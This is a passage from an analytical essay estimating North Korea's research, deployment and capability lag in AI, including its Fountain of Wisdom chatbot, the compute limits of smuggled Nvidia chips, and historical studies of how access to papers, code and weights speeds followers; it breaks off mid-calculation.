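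Sources disagree about when the institute got its name. New Atlas dates the renaming of the old faculty to July 2025, while CHIP's *To nie Claude, a Kim. Korea Północna ma własny ChatGPT* (2026) gives June. But The Asia Business Daily reported that the North Korean broadcast of February 2025 had already featured an institute of that name, and the university's post of 27 June had too. Regime Watch's *National Exhibition of IT Successes Continues in DPRK* (2025) reproduces a North Korean report from October 2025 that still refers to the university's "Artificial Intelligence Faculty". Most likely, a smaller institute existed by February and the whole faculty took its name in the summer, when universities across the country were merging departments. July 2025 is therefore a poor starting date for the institute's work on language models.

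### The Fountain of Wisdom

The university showed "AI Service System 1.0, Fountain of Wisdom" at the national IT exhibition in Pyongyang from 19 to 30 October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. State television broadcast a demonstration in mid-November. The system's deployment lag from ChatGPT is at least 47 months. The 27 months for the Iranian government's prototype is also a lower limit. Sber opened GigaChat to invited testers five months after ChatGPT's release.

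Most of what outsiders know about the program comes from Martyn Williams, an analyst at 38 North who studied the television footage. His findings appear in New Atlas and in CzechCrunch's *ChatGPT po severokorejsku. Tamní režim ukázal vlastní umělou inteligenci*. The program answers questions in Korean and English and can translate. Earlier questions on the screen were about the compatibility of game-making software and which medicine to take for a headache. Before a question reaches the language model, a classifier sorts it into a type, such as "factual knowledge question", and can probably block it. A warning on the screen limits users to questions about science and technology and forbids political ones.

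A banner beside the computer described the model as "our style", a phrase North Koreans commonly use for things they developed themselves. 38 North nevertheless thinks the university probably adapted a foreign open-weight model, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, mainly because that would be cheaper. North Korea has no known large data centre for training a strong model, while anyone can download Gemma or Qwen and run the smaller versions on a modest PC. The warning also fits this explanation. It would be unnecessary if the model knew only science and technology, so the model probably has general knowledge, as Gemma and Qwen do.

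The argument about cost is strong for a good model and weak for a poor one. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about

6 × *N* × *D* FLOP

where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of pieces of text that the model reads in training. A model with 1 billion weights and 20 billion pieces of text needs 6 × 10⁹ × 2 × 10¹⁰ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A good gaming card that sustains 5 × 10¹³ FLOP a second would finish in 28 days. The result would be slightly smaller than GPT-2 and would answer science questions badly, but it could look impressive on television if the presenters chose the questions.

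Google trained the 4-billion-weight version of Gemma 3 on 4 trillion tokens, using about 10²³ FLOP. The same card would need about 60 years to do that much computation. A hundred cards working together perfectly would need seven months, which a determined state could perhaps manage. The training text might be the bigger obstacle, since someone would have to collect trillions of words from abroad. Downloading the finished model avoids both problems and takes minutes.

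The other evidence for a foreign base is weaker. CHIP argues that the chatbot's ability to answer in both Korean and English most likely comes from Gemma or Qwen, but North Korean universities have worked on translation for years and could have trained a small bilingual model. The interface looks like ChatGPT's, which shows only that its designers had seen ChatGPT. Choi says that North Korea imports foreign open-source models and adapts them extensively. This makes it more likely that the chatbot's makers did so, though he was speaking before the exhibition.

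Nothing in the footage identifies the base model or the machine it runs on. Tom's Hardware lists four possibilities: a model the university trained itself, a fine-tuned foreign model, a system that retrieves text from approved sources, and a foreign model given only special instructions. More than one could be true, since a fine-tuned foreign model such as Qwen could also retrieve text from approved sources. A tester with access could probably settle the question by comparing the chatbot's mistakes with those of the candidate models, or by examining how it splits text into pieces, which differs between model families.

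An open-weight base would change the research lag but not the deployment lag, which depends only on when the two products appeared. The research lag should then be measured from Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers made from the smallest LLaMA model in March 2023, 43 months before the exhibition. Iranian researchers had published PersianMind 33 months before the exhibition, so North Korea was slow even for an isolated country, unless it had working versions that it didn't show. The plan had been public for 16 months by then.

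The capability lag depends even more on the base model. Small models that run on a gaming graphics card have trailed the frontier by up to a year. If the university used Gemma 3, released in March 2025, the model was 19 months old at the exhibition, and the capability lag is up to 31 months. The lag would be about a year if the university downloaded a new model just before the exhibition. The versions that run on an ordinary office PC are weaker, and poor fine-tuning could make any of them worse. If the university trained a model from scratch to about the level of GPT-2, the capability lag is more than seven and a half years.

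### What specialists conclude

Choi sums up North Korea as a "resource-constrained fast follower". In his view, it can't develop models that need enormous capital, but it quickly absorbs foreign open-source work, shrinks it to run on weak hardware and applies it in industry. He cites papers on weather forecasting, identifying crop pests and diseases, and other practical uses.

The papers support the second half of this description well, since they show North Korean researchers concentrating on small models with practical uses. "Fast" is harder to support. The work in the January 2025 journals lags by six to ten years, although the ChatGPT and LLaMA paper would fit the description if it is as Choi says. His evidence on performance also comes mostly from the researchers themselves. One team reported that its AI weather system had cut forecast errors by 20 to 30%, but that was relative to its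 own earlier forecasts, which may have been poor. Choi says that such figures need verification.

In June 2026, the Institute for National Security Strategy, a South Korean think tank, similarly described North Korea's AI as built for specific tasks and run on older hardware. This description agrees with what the journals print, but it may not be independent of Choi's assessment, since anyone studying North Korean AI from outside has to use much the same articles and broadcasts.

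Yoon's study is more about state strategy than technical level. Yoon finds that North Korean thinking on AI matches the international discussion but comes later, and concludes from the January 2025 journals that researchers are adapting international methods to local needs. Yoon also says they couldn't achieve their work on the Korean language by imitation alone. This is only partly right, because although they need their own Korean data, the method in the speech article closely resembles one foreign researchers published in 2018. Yoon warns that such short articles don't allow an objective assessment.

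The study also tracks the state's budget. Planned spending on science rose by 9.5% in 2024 and 9.0% in 2025, while total spending rose by less than 4% each year. North Korea publishes only these growth rates, and the science budget includes the space programme, so AI's share is unknown. More money could shorten the lag in the next few years, but the budget figures don't measure the current lag.

Choi, Yoon and Kim Hyuk all place North Korea behind the leading countries, and none of them gives a number of years.

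### An estimate for each kind of lag

In the table, publications give upper bounds on the lag, and products that no outsider has tested give lower bounds. "Contact" marks cases where North Koreans had learned of foreign work but are not known to have reproduced it.

| North Korean event | Frontier event | Lag | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Azalea 6 and 7 phones, 2020 | Neural-network face recognition on the iPhone X, November 2017 | Deployment, 26–37 months | Lower |
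| Ryongma translator on phones, 2021 | Offline neural translation for ordinary phones, April 2018 | Deployment, 33–44 months | Lower |
| Battle-game article, 2022 | Reinforcement learning in StarCraft battles, September 2012 | Research, about 10 years | Upper |
| In-depth paper on generative AI, January 2024 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Contact, 14 months | Upper |
| GPT-4 material filmed, February 2025 | GPT-4, March 2023 | Contact, 23 months | Upper |
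| University paper on ChatGPT and LLaMA, 2025 | LLaMA, February 2023 | Research, 23–34 months | Upper |
| Fountain of Wisdom, October 2026 | ChatGPT, November 2022 | Deployment, 47 months | Lower |

The research lag is at most six to ten years for most deep-learning methods. For language models it seems to be two to three years, but that estimate rests on Choi's description of one paper. The two neural-network articles from 1997 and 2006 lagged by about nine and 13 years. The lag has therefore probably shrunk since then, clearly for language models if Choi is right, but only modestly for other methods. Language models may be the exception because they have drawn so much attention worldwide, including from the North Korean leadership.

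The deployment lag is about two to four years, or longer if the products did not work when their makers said they did. The improved speech-recognition software of 2016 lagged by about four years. There is no trend in these figures, but one wouldn't expect a clear trend from so few cases and from products as different as phones and chatbots. The only comparable product from the 1990s is the Go program.

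Nobody has measured a capability lag for any North Korean system since Eunbyul. The chatbot more likely runs on a recent open-weight model, in which case a reasonable guess is that it lags the frontier by one to three years, or roughly 14 to 40 points on Epoch's index. If the university trained a small model itself, the lag could exceed seven years. Either way, it is longer than Eunbyul's, which was close to zero in the late 1990s, even though North Korea's researchers probably learn of foreign methods sooner now than they did then.

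## How much public papers, code and weights shorten the lag

North Korean researchers seem to have followed foreign work on language models after two to three years, and most other deep-learning work after as many as ten. Most of the foreign work was free on the internet from the start, so open publication clearly does not eliminate the lag. An analyst can estimate how much publication shortens the lag by splitting it into the stages a follower goes through and asking which stages each kind of release shortens.

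### The stages of a lag

A group behind the frontier learns that something is possible, gets the documents that describe it, understands them, reproduces the result and reports it. If these stages happen one after another, the lag is the sum of their lengths plus any time the group spends waiting. North Korea's meteorologists first published on neural networks at least nine years after the technique had reached the country. A release abroad doesn't shorten such a wait unless it impresses the officials who set priorities.

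An announcement, such as OpenAI's preview of o1 in September 2024, ends the first stage. It can also speed up reproduction, because a group that knows an approach has worked has good reason to keep trying after early failures.

A paper that describes the full method gives followers the documentation they need and saves them from searching for settings that work. If a method has six settings with three plausible values each, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations, and a paper that lists all six settings leaves only one to try.

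Code shortens both understanding and reproduction, but the training run takes as long as before.

Public weights also let the group skip the training run if it only wants to use or adapt the model. Papers, code and weights don't shorten the reporting stage, which depends on the follower's own journals, censors and exhibition dates.

### A worked example

Suppose a foreign company launches a new kind of question-answering program and, on the same day, publishes everything it intends to publish. A group in an isolated country wants a similar program in its own language. The following assumptions are invented but plausible.

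- The news takes two months to reach the group. A colleague with internet access then needs one month to download the files and pass them on.
- If the company publishes no method, another foreign laboratory works it out and publishes a paper 14 months after the launch.
- The group needs five months to understand the method from a paper, or three if it also has the code. Learning to run a finished model takes one month.
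- Writing and correcting its own program takes seven months, or two with the company's code. Training takes another five months. With the weights, two months of fine-tuning replace all this work.
- Preparing the program for an exhibition takes four months.

| Stage, in months | Announcement only | Paper | Paper and code | Paper, code and weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learning that it is possible | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
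| Getting the documents | 13 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Understanding them | 5 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Reproducing or adapting | 12 | 12 | 7 | 2 |
| Reporting | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Deployment lag | 36 | 24 | 17 | 10 |

The paper saves 12 months, the code another seven and the weights seven more. These savings depend heavily on the assumptions. If the group has a fifth as much computing power, training takes 25 months instead of five, and the four totals become 56, 44, 37 and 10 months. The weights then save 27 months, while the paper and the code save the same as before.

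If the authorities instead take an extra 11 months to approve a download, every total rises by 11 months. The lag goes from 24 to 35 months with a paper alone, and more than doubles with weights, from 10 to 21. When a state restricts its own researchers, its lag therefore grows by a larger proportion if foreign developers are more open.

The dates for North Korea's Fountain of Wisdom chatbot, which the university exhibited 47 months after ChatGPT's release, allow a rough version of this accounting. The in-depth North Korean paper on generative AI had appeared by month 14, so at least some researchers in the country had the documents and had begun to understand them. By then, Meta's Llama 2 weights had been public for six months. At least 33 of the 47 months therefore went on later stages or waiting, unless the chatbot's makers had no contact with the researchers who wrote the paper. More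 openness abroad would probably have done little to shorten those 33 months.

### What happened when access to science changed

Four historical studies measure how scientists responded when foreign work became harder or easier to get. None covers AI or gives a lag in months, but each singles out a barrier that also matters for an isolated country.

The First World War suddenly cut scientists off from foreign research. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the delay from the date stamps that Harvard's librarians put on arriving journals. A German chemistry journal took about 26 days to arrive before the war and about 500 days in 1917. It still took about 100 days in the early 1920s, when Allied scientists were boycotting German and Austrian colleagues, and the delay was almost back to normal by 1927. The British journal *Nature* never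 took longer than about a month. Scientists also met far less often, holding 443 large international congresses from 1900 to 1914 and only seven from 1915 to 1918.

Iaria and colleagues then examined the references in 35,126 papers from 1905 to 1930, comparing citations of recent research from the enemy camp with those of recent research from the author's own country. After 1914, the enemy camp's share fell by 0.22 relative to the home share, which they describe as a decline of about 85%. That figure combines the fall in enemy citations with the rise in home citations, so it doesn't mean that enemy citations fell by 85%. The same method gives a 131% decline for citations of the very best enemy research, which would be impossible for an ordinary percentage. Because the shares add up to one, the two changes can be calculated separately. The enemy camp's share of references fell by about half,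 from roughly 26% to 13%.

Late delivery can't easily explain even a fall by half. "Recent" research meant work from the preceding five years, so a journal that arrived 16 months late would still have left more than three and a half of those years available. Most libraries were probably worse off than Harvard's, and scientists had also stopped meeting. After the boycott ended in 1926, the relative share was still 0.19 below its pre-war level, although journals were arriving almost as quickly as before.

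Iaria and colleagues conclude that scientists probably did not know about newer enemy research, rather than reading it and refusing to cite it. A refusal to cite the enemy should also have reduced citations of enemy work from before the war, but these did not fall disproportionately.

The loss of access also reduced output. American biochemists had relied on frontier research from the enemy camp, while American biologists had relied more on work done at home. After 1914 the biochemists published about 30% fewer papers than expected from the comparison with the biologists. Relying on the most cited 1% of research had at least twice the effect of relying on the top 3%. The pattern remained when Iaria and colleagues left out chemists, many of whom had gone into weapons work, and when they allowed for separate trends in each camp and field.

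This is strong evidence that cutting scientists off from the best foreign work harms their research. It can't separate the effect of papers from that of conferences and personal contact, because scientists lost access to all of them at the same time. It also measures original research by people already near the frontier, whereas a North Korean group mostly wants to reproduce what others have done. Isolation probably harms that kind of work too, but not by the same amount.

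North Korea's government is a barrier to foreign ideas, as communist governments in Europe were before 1989. In *Book Translations as Idea Flows* (2014), Ran Abramitzky and Isabelle Sin studied how about 800,000 book translations changed when those governments fell. Translations from Western languages into the languages of communist countries rose several-fold and soon approached the level usual between Western countries. Translations between communist countries' languages fell by about two thirds. The Soviet satellite states and the Baltic countries caught up more fully than the rest of the former Soviet Union.

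The foreign books already existed, so the increase must have come from changes in the receiving countries. This makes the case the closest parallel to a state that restricts its own researchers. But the end of communism also ended state publishing plans and created a market for popular Western books, so the increase reflects more than the end of censorship. A state can also ban books for the public while supplying foreign research to scientists. From the early 1950s, a Soviet institute, VINITI, published Russian summaries of foreign scientific papers on a very large scale. North Korea's scientific information agency and science network could play a similar role, in which case the general population's access would be a poor guide to an AI institute's.

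High prices had limited access to German science books. In 1942 the United States began a programme that seized German-owned copyrights and licensed American publishers to print exact copies. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2018) covers 334 of these books, 274 in chemistry and 60 in mathematics. Their average price fell by 25%. A standard handbook of organic chemistry fell from $2,000 to $400 and sold more than 600 sets.

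To separate the programme's effect from the possible effect of American science growing after the war, Biasi and Moser compared English-language citations of each book with citations of the same book by authors writing in other languages, who benefited less from the American reprints. They also compared the reprinted books with Swiss books, which the programme could not cover because Switzerland was neutral. Combining the two comparisons, they estimate that the programme raised English-language citations of the reprinted books by 67%. By 1956 both rich and poor American libraries had the reprints, while the Swiss books remained concentrated at Yale and Chicago. In the version published in 2021, they confirm that scientists at less wealthy institutions drove the increase.

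Library cards show that scientists began borrowing the reprints around 1946, and the rise in citations became statistically clear in 1947, five years after the programme began. The war explains some of that delay, but scientists evidently don't start using documents as soon as they reach the country. The gain was also larger in mathematics than in chemistry. Biasi and Moser attribute this to laboratories, because chemists still need equipment however cheap their books are, while mathematicians need little more than paper. An isolated country would likewise need equipment as well as papers to train large models, but much less of it to work on small, efficient algorithms.

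The reprints were cheaper copies for scientists who were free to buy and read them. For a North Korean researcher, getting permission to go online is a much bigger problem than the price of a foreign paper. The study is therefore better evidence of how much having a document helps than of how much lowering its price helps.

Evans and Reimer (2009), in *Open access and global participation in science*, separated the effect on citations of a journal going online from that of its becoming free. Overall, citations rose more when a journal first went online through a commercial provider, but in poor countries they rose more when it became free. According to The Scientist's *Online access = more citations*, free access raised citations by about 8% overall, but by nearly 20% in Bulgaria and Chile and by more than 25% in Turkey and Brazil.

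*Open access papers used more in developing world* (2009) reports an even smaller gain of 12–16% in the poorest countries, such as Afghanistan, Uganda and Nepal. Evans attributed this partly to limited electronic access and partly to the difficulty of becoming a scientist there. North Korea also has limited internet access, but its state trains many scientists and can give selected ones a connection. It could therefore gain more than 12–16%, at least in the institutes the state favours.

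The figures may also be too low for AI. *Open Access Benefits for the Developed and Developing World*, a critique of the study, points out that Evans and Reimer measured what happened when a journal opened its articles after an embargo of up to a year or more. Most AI papers are free on the day they appear. Leading AI models are surpassed within months, so the first year of access is probably worth much more than later years.

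### Reproducing AI research with and without code

The most direct evidence on released code comes from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI*, a 2025 replication study by Odd Erik Gundersen and three colleagues in Norway. They tried to reproduce the results of 30 highly cited AI papers, using the original materials where available. They dropped eight papers because they could not realistically get the data or hardware. Of the remaining 22, they reproduced six fully and five partly.

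The team succeeded at least partly with six of the seven papers that shared both code and data (86%), and with five of the 15 that shared only data (33%). If code made no difference, a gap this large would still arise by chance about 6% of the time. Researchers who share code may also write clearer papers, which could explain some of the gap. But the same team attempted every paper, so differences between teams don't explain it. Poorly documented code helped about as much as well-documented code, which suggests that code is useful mainly because it records what the researchers did.

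Papers alone were enough more often in an older and larger test. In 2019 Edward Raff reported that he had tried to implement the methods in 255 machine-learning papers without using the authors' code, and had succeeded with 63.5% of them. He was an experienced researcher working mostly on methods that interested him, and many of the papers described algorithms that run on an ordinary computer. An isolated group with similar skill might do about as well on such methods.

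Reproducing a paper without its code takes even skilled people a long time. For *PaperBench* (2025), OpenAI researchers asked people with doctoral training in machine learning to reproduce recent conference papers without the original code. On a set of three papers, the best attempts met 41% of the detailed requirements after 48 hours of work. A full reproduction would clearly take longer than a working week, but the result doesn't show how much longer, because the remaining requirements may be harder.

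AI agents can now do much of this work when code is available. CORE-Bench tests whether an agent can install a published paper's code, run it and answer questions about the results. In December 2025 Sayash Kapoor, one of its creators, reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had solved about 95% of the hardest set of tasks. Anthropic does not release that model's weights, but open-weight models trail closed ones by months. A group with a good open-weight coding model and a machine large enough to run it could probably reproduce other foreign work faster, so releasing one model could shorten the lag for many unrelated methods.

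DeepSeek's R1 shows how quickly well-connected groups use each kind of release. On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek published the model's weights and a paper on its training method, but not the training code. Within about a week, developers had posted more than 500 adapted versions on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

The training method also spread quickly, but only on a small scale at first. Within four days, a group at the University of California, Berkeley had reproduced its central effect in a simple number game for about $30. Reproducing its full strength took longer. In March, a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University reported that its first attempt had scored 30 points on a mathematics competition, compared with the 47 DeepSeek had reported for a model of the same size. The team reached 50 after working out several details missing from DeepSeek's paper, and then released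 its own code.

It took about a week to adapt the weights, and about two months for one of the best-equipped teams in the world to match the method. That team started from an open-weight model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, and would have taken much longer if it had first had to train a base model.

Isolated countries take longer to build on published weights. Stanford researchers built Alpaca 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA, while Iran's PersianMind came six months after Llama 2. North Korea has no well-dated case of building on published weights.

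### Why weights are different

A group that has a paper or code still has to train the model itself, whereas released weights are the result of training that someone has already done. Released weights can therefore shorten a group's deployment lag without shortening its research lag at all. In the worked example, the group exhibits its program after 10 months if it uses the company's weights. To train the same kind of model itself, it needs 17 months with the paper and code, whether or not the weights are public. An outsider who sees the exhibition and concludes that the group is 10 months behind in research will underestimate the lag by at least seven months.

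Public weights might even lengthen the research lag. A group that can download a good model has less reason to spend scarce computing time training a worse one, so it gets less practice. Yandex switched from training its own model to adapting Qwen, but it presumably still has people who know how to train a large model. A country that has never trained one could adapt foreign models for years without learning to train its own.

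The effect on capability lag is easier to calculate:

capability lag ≈ how far the released model trailed the frontier when it came out + months from its release to the follower's product

Suppose the group in the example adapts a model that was four months behind the frontier, which is about the recent average for the best open-weight models. If fine-tuning neither improves nor damages the model, the group's program is 14 months behind when the group shows it. If the group's computers can run only a small model that was already a year behind, the lag is 22 months. The lag grows by a month for every month the group keeps using the same model, unless progress at the frontier stops.

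### Are fast followers simply better equipped?

Comparing how quickly different followers matched different frontier models can't separate the effect of openness from that of staff and equipment. Followers with skilled staff and many chips might be fast regardless of what others release. Meta took 23 months to match GPT-3 with a detailed paper to work from, while DeepSeek took four months to follow o1 with much less published detail. These two cases alone would suggest that publication slows followers down, but GPT-3 required a huge training run by the standards of 2020, while DeepSeek already had a suitable base model.

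The historical studies come closer to isolating the effect of access, because access changed while much else stayed the same. American biochemists did not become worse equipped than American biologists in 1914. Nor did English-speaking chemists improve relative to authors in other languages in a way that affected only their use of the reprinted German books and not the Swiss ones. In the Norwegian replication study, the same people tried to reproduce all the papers. In each case better access led to more use of the work or more success in reproducing it, so openness has an effect of its own.

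Equipment and skill determine how much a follower gains from a paper. The reprints helped chemists less than mathematicians, and free journals helped the poorest countries less than middle-income ones. In the First World War study, scientists with above-median output lost 5 to 15 times as many papers as those below the median. Part of the difference arises because scientists who publish more have more papers to lose, but Iaria and colleagues also take it as a sign that better scientists make more use of frontier research.

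Weights can save more time for poorly equipped groups than for well-equipped ones. In the worked example, they saved seven months for a group that could train its own model in five months, and 27 months for a group that would have needed 25. A well-equipped follower gains mainly from papers and code because it can act on them, while a poorly equipped one gains more from weights, provided it has machines that can run the model.

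## What publication does not supply: skill, people and computing power

At least twice, a closed state has built a large machine from a foreign design that was already public. Britain opened the Calder Hall nuclear power station in October 1956 and published its design. North Korea modelled its reactor at Yongbyon on Calder Hall and started operating it in 1986, about 30 years later. In April 1964 the American company IBM announced its System/360 computers, and its customer manuals described exactly what each instruction did. The Soviet Union began producing machines to the same specification around 1972, eight years later.

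Much of this time passed before the followers started work. North Korea began construction in 1979 or 1980, so it waited about 23 years and then built for about six. The Soviet government decided to copy System/360 at the end of 1967, nearly four years after IBM announced it, and production began more than four years after that decision.

Once they had started, neither follower was faster than the originator. Britain built Calder Hall in just over three years. IBM settled on its plan for System/360 at the end of 1961 and delivered the first machines in 1965. A public design saves a follower from trying alternatives that don't work, but the follower still needs factories, materials and trained people. The frontier also moves while the follower builds. IBM announced the successor to System/360 in June 1970, before the Soviet copies were in production.

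These cases probably understate how long it takes to work from documents alone. North Korean scientists had trained in the Soviet Union since the 1950s, and a Soviet-supplied research reactor was running at Yongbyon by 1965. By most accounts, the Soviet computer designers also obtained some IBM machines and software.

### Skill that documents leave out

The sociologist Harry Collins studied how British laboratories copied a new type of gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced in 1970. In *The TEA Set* (1974) he reported that nobody had built a working laser from written sources alone. Every group that succeeded had been in personal contact with people who had already built one. Talking to a well-informed intermediary who had never built one wasn't enough. Some builders got the length of certain electrical leads right without knowing that it mattered, so they couldn't have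 written it down.

In a later case that Collins studied, Western scientists were the followers. Physicists in Moscow had reported that sapphire crystals lose vibrational energy extremely slowly. For about 20 years, Western laboratories failed to repeat the measurement. A group in Glasgow managed it in 1999, after the Russian and British scientists had spent time in each other's laboratories.

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the argument to nuclear weapons in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), for which they interviewed American designers. They argue that designers develop their judgement by practising alongside experienced colleagues. They also argue that if everyone stopped designing weapons for long enough, later builders would have to rediscover part of the skill, even with the documents. They point out that the early programmes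 that followed the first still took years, although the first had shown that a bomb was possible. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and took nearly six years to test one, although some of its scientists had worked on the American project.

Shortages of material and money explain some of those six years, so the British case can't show how much of the delay was due to missing skill. Collins's evidence is better here because his groups had money and equipment and still failed without personal contact.

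Software probably depends less on this kind of skill. Someone who copies a laser has to build it from a description, but a downloaded program runs whether or not the user knows why each line is there. This may be why the Norwegian replication team found poorly documented code about as useful as well-documented code.

AI developers have also written down much of what would once have been passed on in conversation. When Meta released OPT-175B in 2022, it also published the engineers' logbook. Over about two months, the engineers had restarted the training run by hand at least 35 times and replaced more than 100 machines. A newcomer can read what went wrong and what the engineers tried, which the laser builders Collins studied could not do.

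Reading a training logbook doesn't teach people to recognise the same problem in their own training runs, and most leading companies no longer publish one. Even the well-equipped ByteDance and Tsinghua team needed about two months to work out what DeepSeek's paper on R1 had left out. Lacking this skill might delay a less experienced group by a year on a large model, but this is a guess. The delay would be much shorter on a small model, because the group can run a failed experiment again the next day.

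AI tools may now replace some expert colleagues. Michael Barnhart, an investigator at the American security company DTEX, told Voice of America in *북한 해커, AI와 결합해 더 정교해져* that North Korea's less skilled remote workers use AI to do jobs that once required years of training. He was talking about ordinary computer work, but a chatbot can explain an error message from model-training code just as well. It is probably less help with a problem that few people have met and nobody has described.

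### People who carry the rest

Joint research is the best-documented way for North Koreans to learn from people with experience. 38 North counted 161 North Korean papers from 2017 to 2023, and roughly 70 of them had Chinese co-authors. In those years, North Koreans wrote papers with people at 45 foreign institutions in at least 12 countries. Several of the most active Chinese partners, including Harbin Institute of Technology, are universities in the northeast, near the border.

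Not all of the 70 were strictly about AI. Many of the papers written with researchers in other countries had little to do with AI, and some only reviewed an event that North Koreans had attended. A name on a paper also doesn't show who taught whom.

The 2017 paper on robot motors, which two North Koreans wrote with colleagues in China and the United States, is a clearer case. One of the North Koreans, Ryongho Jon, had earned his doctorate at Northeastern University in China, where his co-author Zhanshan Wang is a professor. The same four people had published on the subject in 2016 with money from the same Chinese foundations. Jon therefore had years of contact with a specialist, and Collins found that the laser builders he studied needed such contact. The timing also suggests that at least some of the joint papers published after the Security Council's November 2016 suspension came from projects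 begun before it.

Kim Kwang Hyok, who directs Kim Il Sung University's AI institute, said in 2025 that North Korea was also sending "exchange students, interns and researchers" to Russia and other countries, according to The Moscow Times. He gave no numbers and didn't say what they study. Russia could teach them a good deal, since Yandex and Sber have both trained large models. It is less able to supply computing hardware. A former South Korean diplomat who worked in Moscow said Russia itself relies on imports for high-performance chips.

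Employment is another way to acquire skills and technology. Thousands of North Koreans work remotely for foreign companies under false identities, mainly to earn money for the state. 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* reports that some of them look for jobs at AI companies, where they get on-the-job training and access to private technology. In one case, a worker used a language model to suggest answers to technical questions during an interview with an AI-focused organisation. About 20 other companies offering AI development roles showed interest in him the same day.

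If such a worker got the job, he could learn things that never appear in a paper, such as which experiments failed. But the case, which comes from an unpublished analysis by Barnhart, ends at the job interview. Barnhart told Voice of America that workers do learn how AI works inside these organisations and take the knowledge home. This adds little independent support because it comes from the same investigator. Somebody who needs a chatbot to get through a technical interview may also not learn much from the job, or keep it for long.

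Skilled people also move between fields within North Korea. The leaders of the team that wrote the country's Go program in the 1990s now work in defence science, according to Choi Hyun-kyu, the South Korean specialist quoted in Money Today. If he is right, the state moved the people behind a world-class program to a field where little is published, so civilian papers would understate what North Korea's best researchers can do.

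### Foreign models as assistants

North Koreans also use hosted AI services, despite the bans. Most of the evidence comes from the companies that run them. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts belonging to a North Korean hacking group, which had used them to find experts on regional defence, write simple scripts and draft deceptive emails. North Koreans had therefore begun using such tools within 15 months of ChatGPT's release.

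In August 2025 Anthropic disclosed that North Korean remote workers were using its models to write code, disguise their identities and complete technical assignments, according to *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence* by Kim Sang-bae, a professor at Seoul National University. Anthropic said some of them seemed unable to write basic code without help.

By autumn 2026 this use had become routine for at least one group. Microsoft concluded that the hackers it calls Jade Sleet used AI throughout their daily work, according to VOA's *북한 해킹조직, SI 활용 일상화…사이버 공격 고도화 우려*. The article summarises a November report by South Korea's Institute for National Security Strategy, which found no confirmed case in which North Koreans used AI to carry out a whole attack autonomously, from break-in to payout.

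The companies can count only the accounts they detect, so they probably undercount. Outsiders can't check how the companies decided that an account was North Korean. The uses they describe are hacking and employment fraud, not building AI models. An AI institute could use the same services for programming help or distillation, but there is no public evidence that one has.

Open weights offer a way around the bans. In August 2026 the South Korean security company Genians said that the North Korean group Kimsuky had set up Ollama, GPT4All and Msty, programs for running models on one's own computer (Aaj News, *North Korean hacking group builds AI tools for cyberattacks, report says*, 2026). Anyone can install these programs and load a foreign model in an afternoon, so they don't support the Voice of America interviewer's description of Kimsuky as building a large language model of its own.

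### The chips in North Korean papers

When Kim Hyuk surveyed North Korean AI in January 2024, he wrote that sanctions "may have hindered" its attempts to get hardware, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *North Korea's AI Development Raises Sanctions Concerns, Report Says* noted. More specific evidence has appeared since. In June 2026 Kim Min-jung of INSS published a study of AI papers that researchers at Kim Il Sung University, the State Academy of Sciences and other North Korean institutions had placed in international journals from 2023 to 2026. According to ETtoday's *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (2026), the papers named three American chips:

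- the Nvidia Tesla P100, a data-centre GPU from 2016 with 16 gigabytes of memory in its usual version
- the Nvidia GeForce RTX 2070, a gaming card from 2018 with 8 gigabytes
- the Qualcomm Snapdragon 820, a phone processor from the same period.

The researchers used the chips for work such as speech synthesis and recognising intonation. Kim Min-jung concludes that they have at least laboratory-scale servers and consumer graphics cards, but not necessarily any large AI infrastructure. She takes the phone processor as a sign that they are testing programs on small devices as well as training them on servers. An earlier INSS report, from November 2025, found that North Korean researchers favour algorithms that need little power and data, according to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025).

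The chips probably came through the second-hand market or a third country. UN Security Council Resolution 2397 banned the sale of electrical equipment to North Korea in December 2017. Daily NK, a Seoul-based outlet with sources inside North Korea, reports that state-approved trading companies still smuggle electronics across the Chinese border. North Korea has to smuggle in most of the advanced chips it needs, because South Korean authorities have seen only three semiconductor plants operating there.

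A chip named in a paper may never have been in North Korea, though. If the paper has a Chinese co-author, the experiment could have run in a Chinese laboratory. A P100 could have been used over the internet through Kaggle, a Google-owned website for data scientists that has for years let users run code on the card for free. The list could also understate what North Korea has, because a military institute with newer chips would have good reason not to mention them in a foreign journal.

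### What such chips can train

Nvidia lists the peak speed of the faster version of the P100 as 2.12 × 10¹³ FLOP a second at half precision, the two-byte number format in which models are commonly trained. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. At 30% utilisation, one card does about 6.4 × 10¹² FLOP a second.

Nobody outside knows how many P100s North Korea has. Suppose it has 100. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 puts the training at 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, so the time needed is

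3.14 × 10²³ ÷ (100 × 6.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.9 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 16 years.

Even this estimate is optimistic. Google researchers calculated in their 2022 paper on the language model PaLM that OpenAI had reached only 21% utilisation with GPT-3. At that utilisation, the 100 cards would need 22 years.

GPT-3 also wouldn't fit in the memory of 100 P100s. In standard training, a computer must store each weight, the latest correction to it and several running averages. *ZeRO* (2020), by Samyam Rajbhandari and colleagues at Microsoft, puts the total at 16 bytes per weight. GPT-3's 175 billion weights therefore need 2.8 terabytes, but the cards have only 1.6. The group would need at least 175 cards, or would have to keep part of the data in slower memory and accept a longer run.

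Fine-tuning is much easier. A light method freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The calculation still has to pass through the whole model, so the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per piece of text is a reasonable estimate on a card with little memory. For a model with 7 billion weights and 100 million pieces of text, that gives

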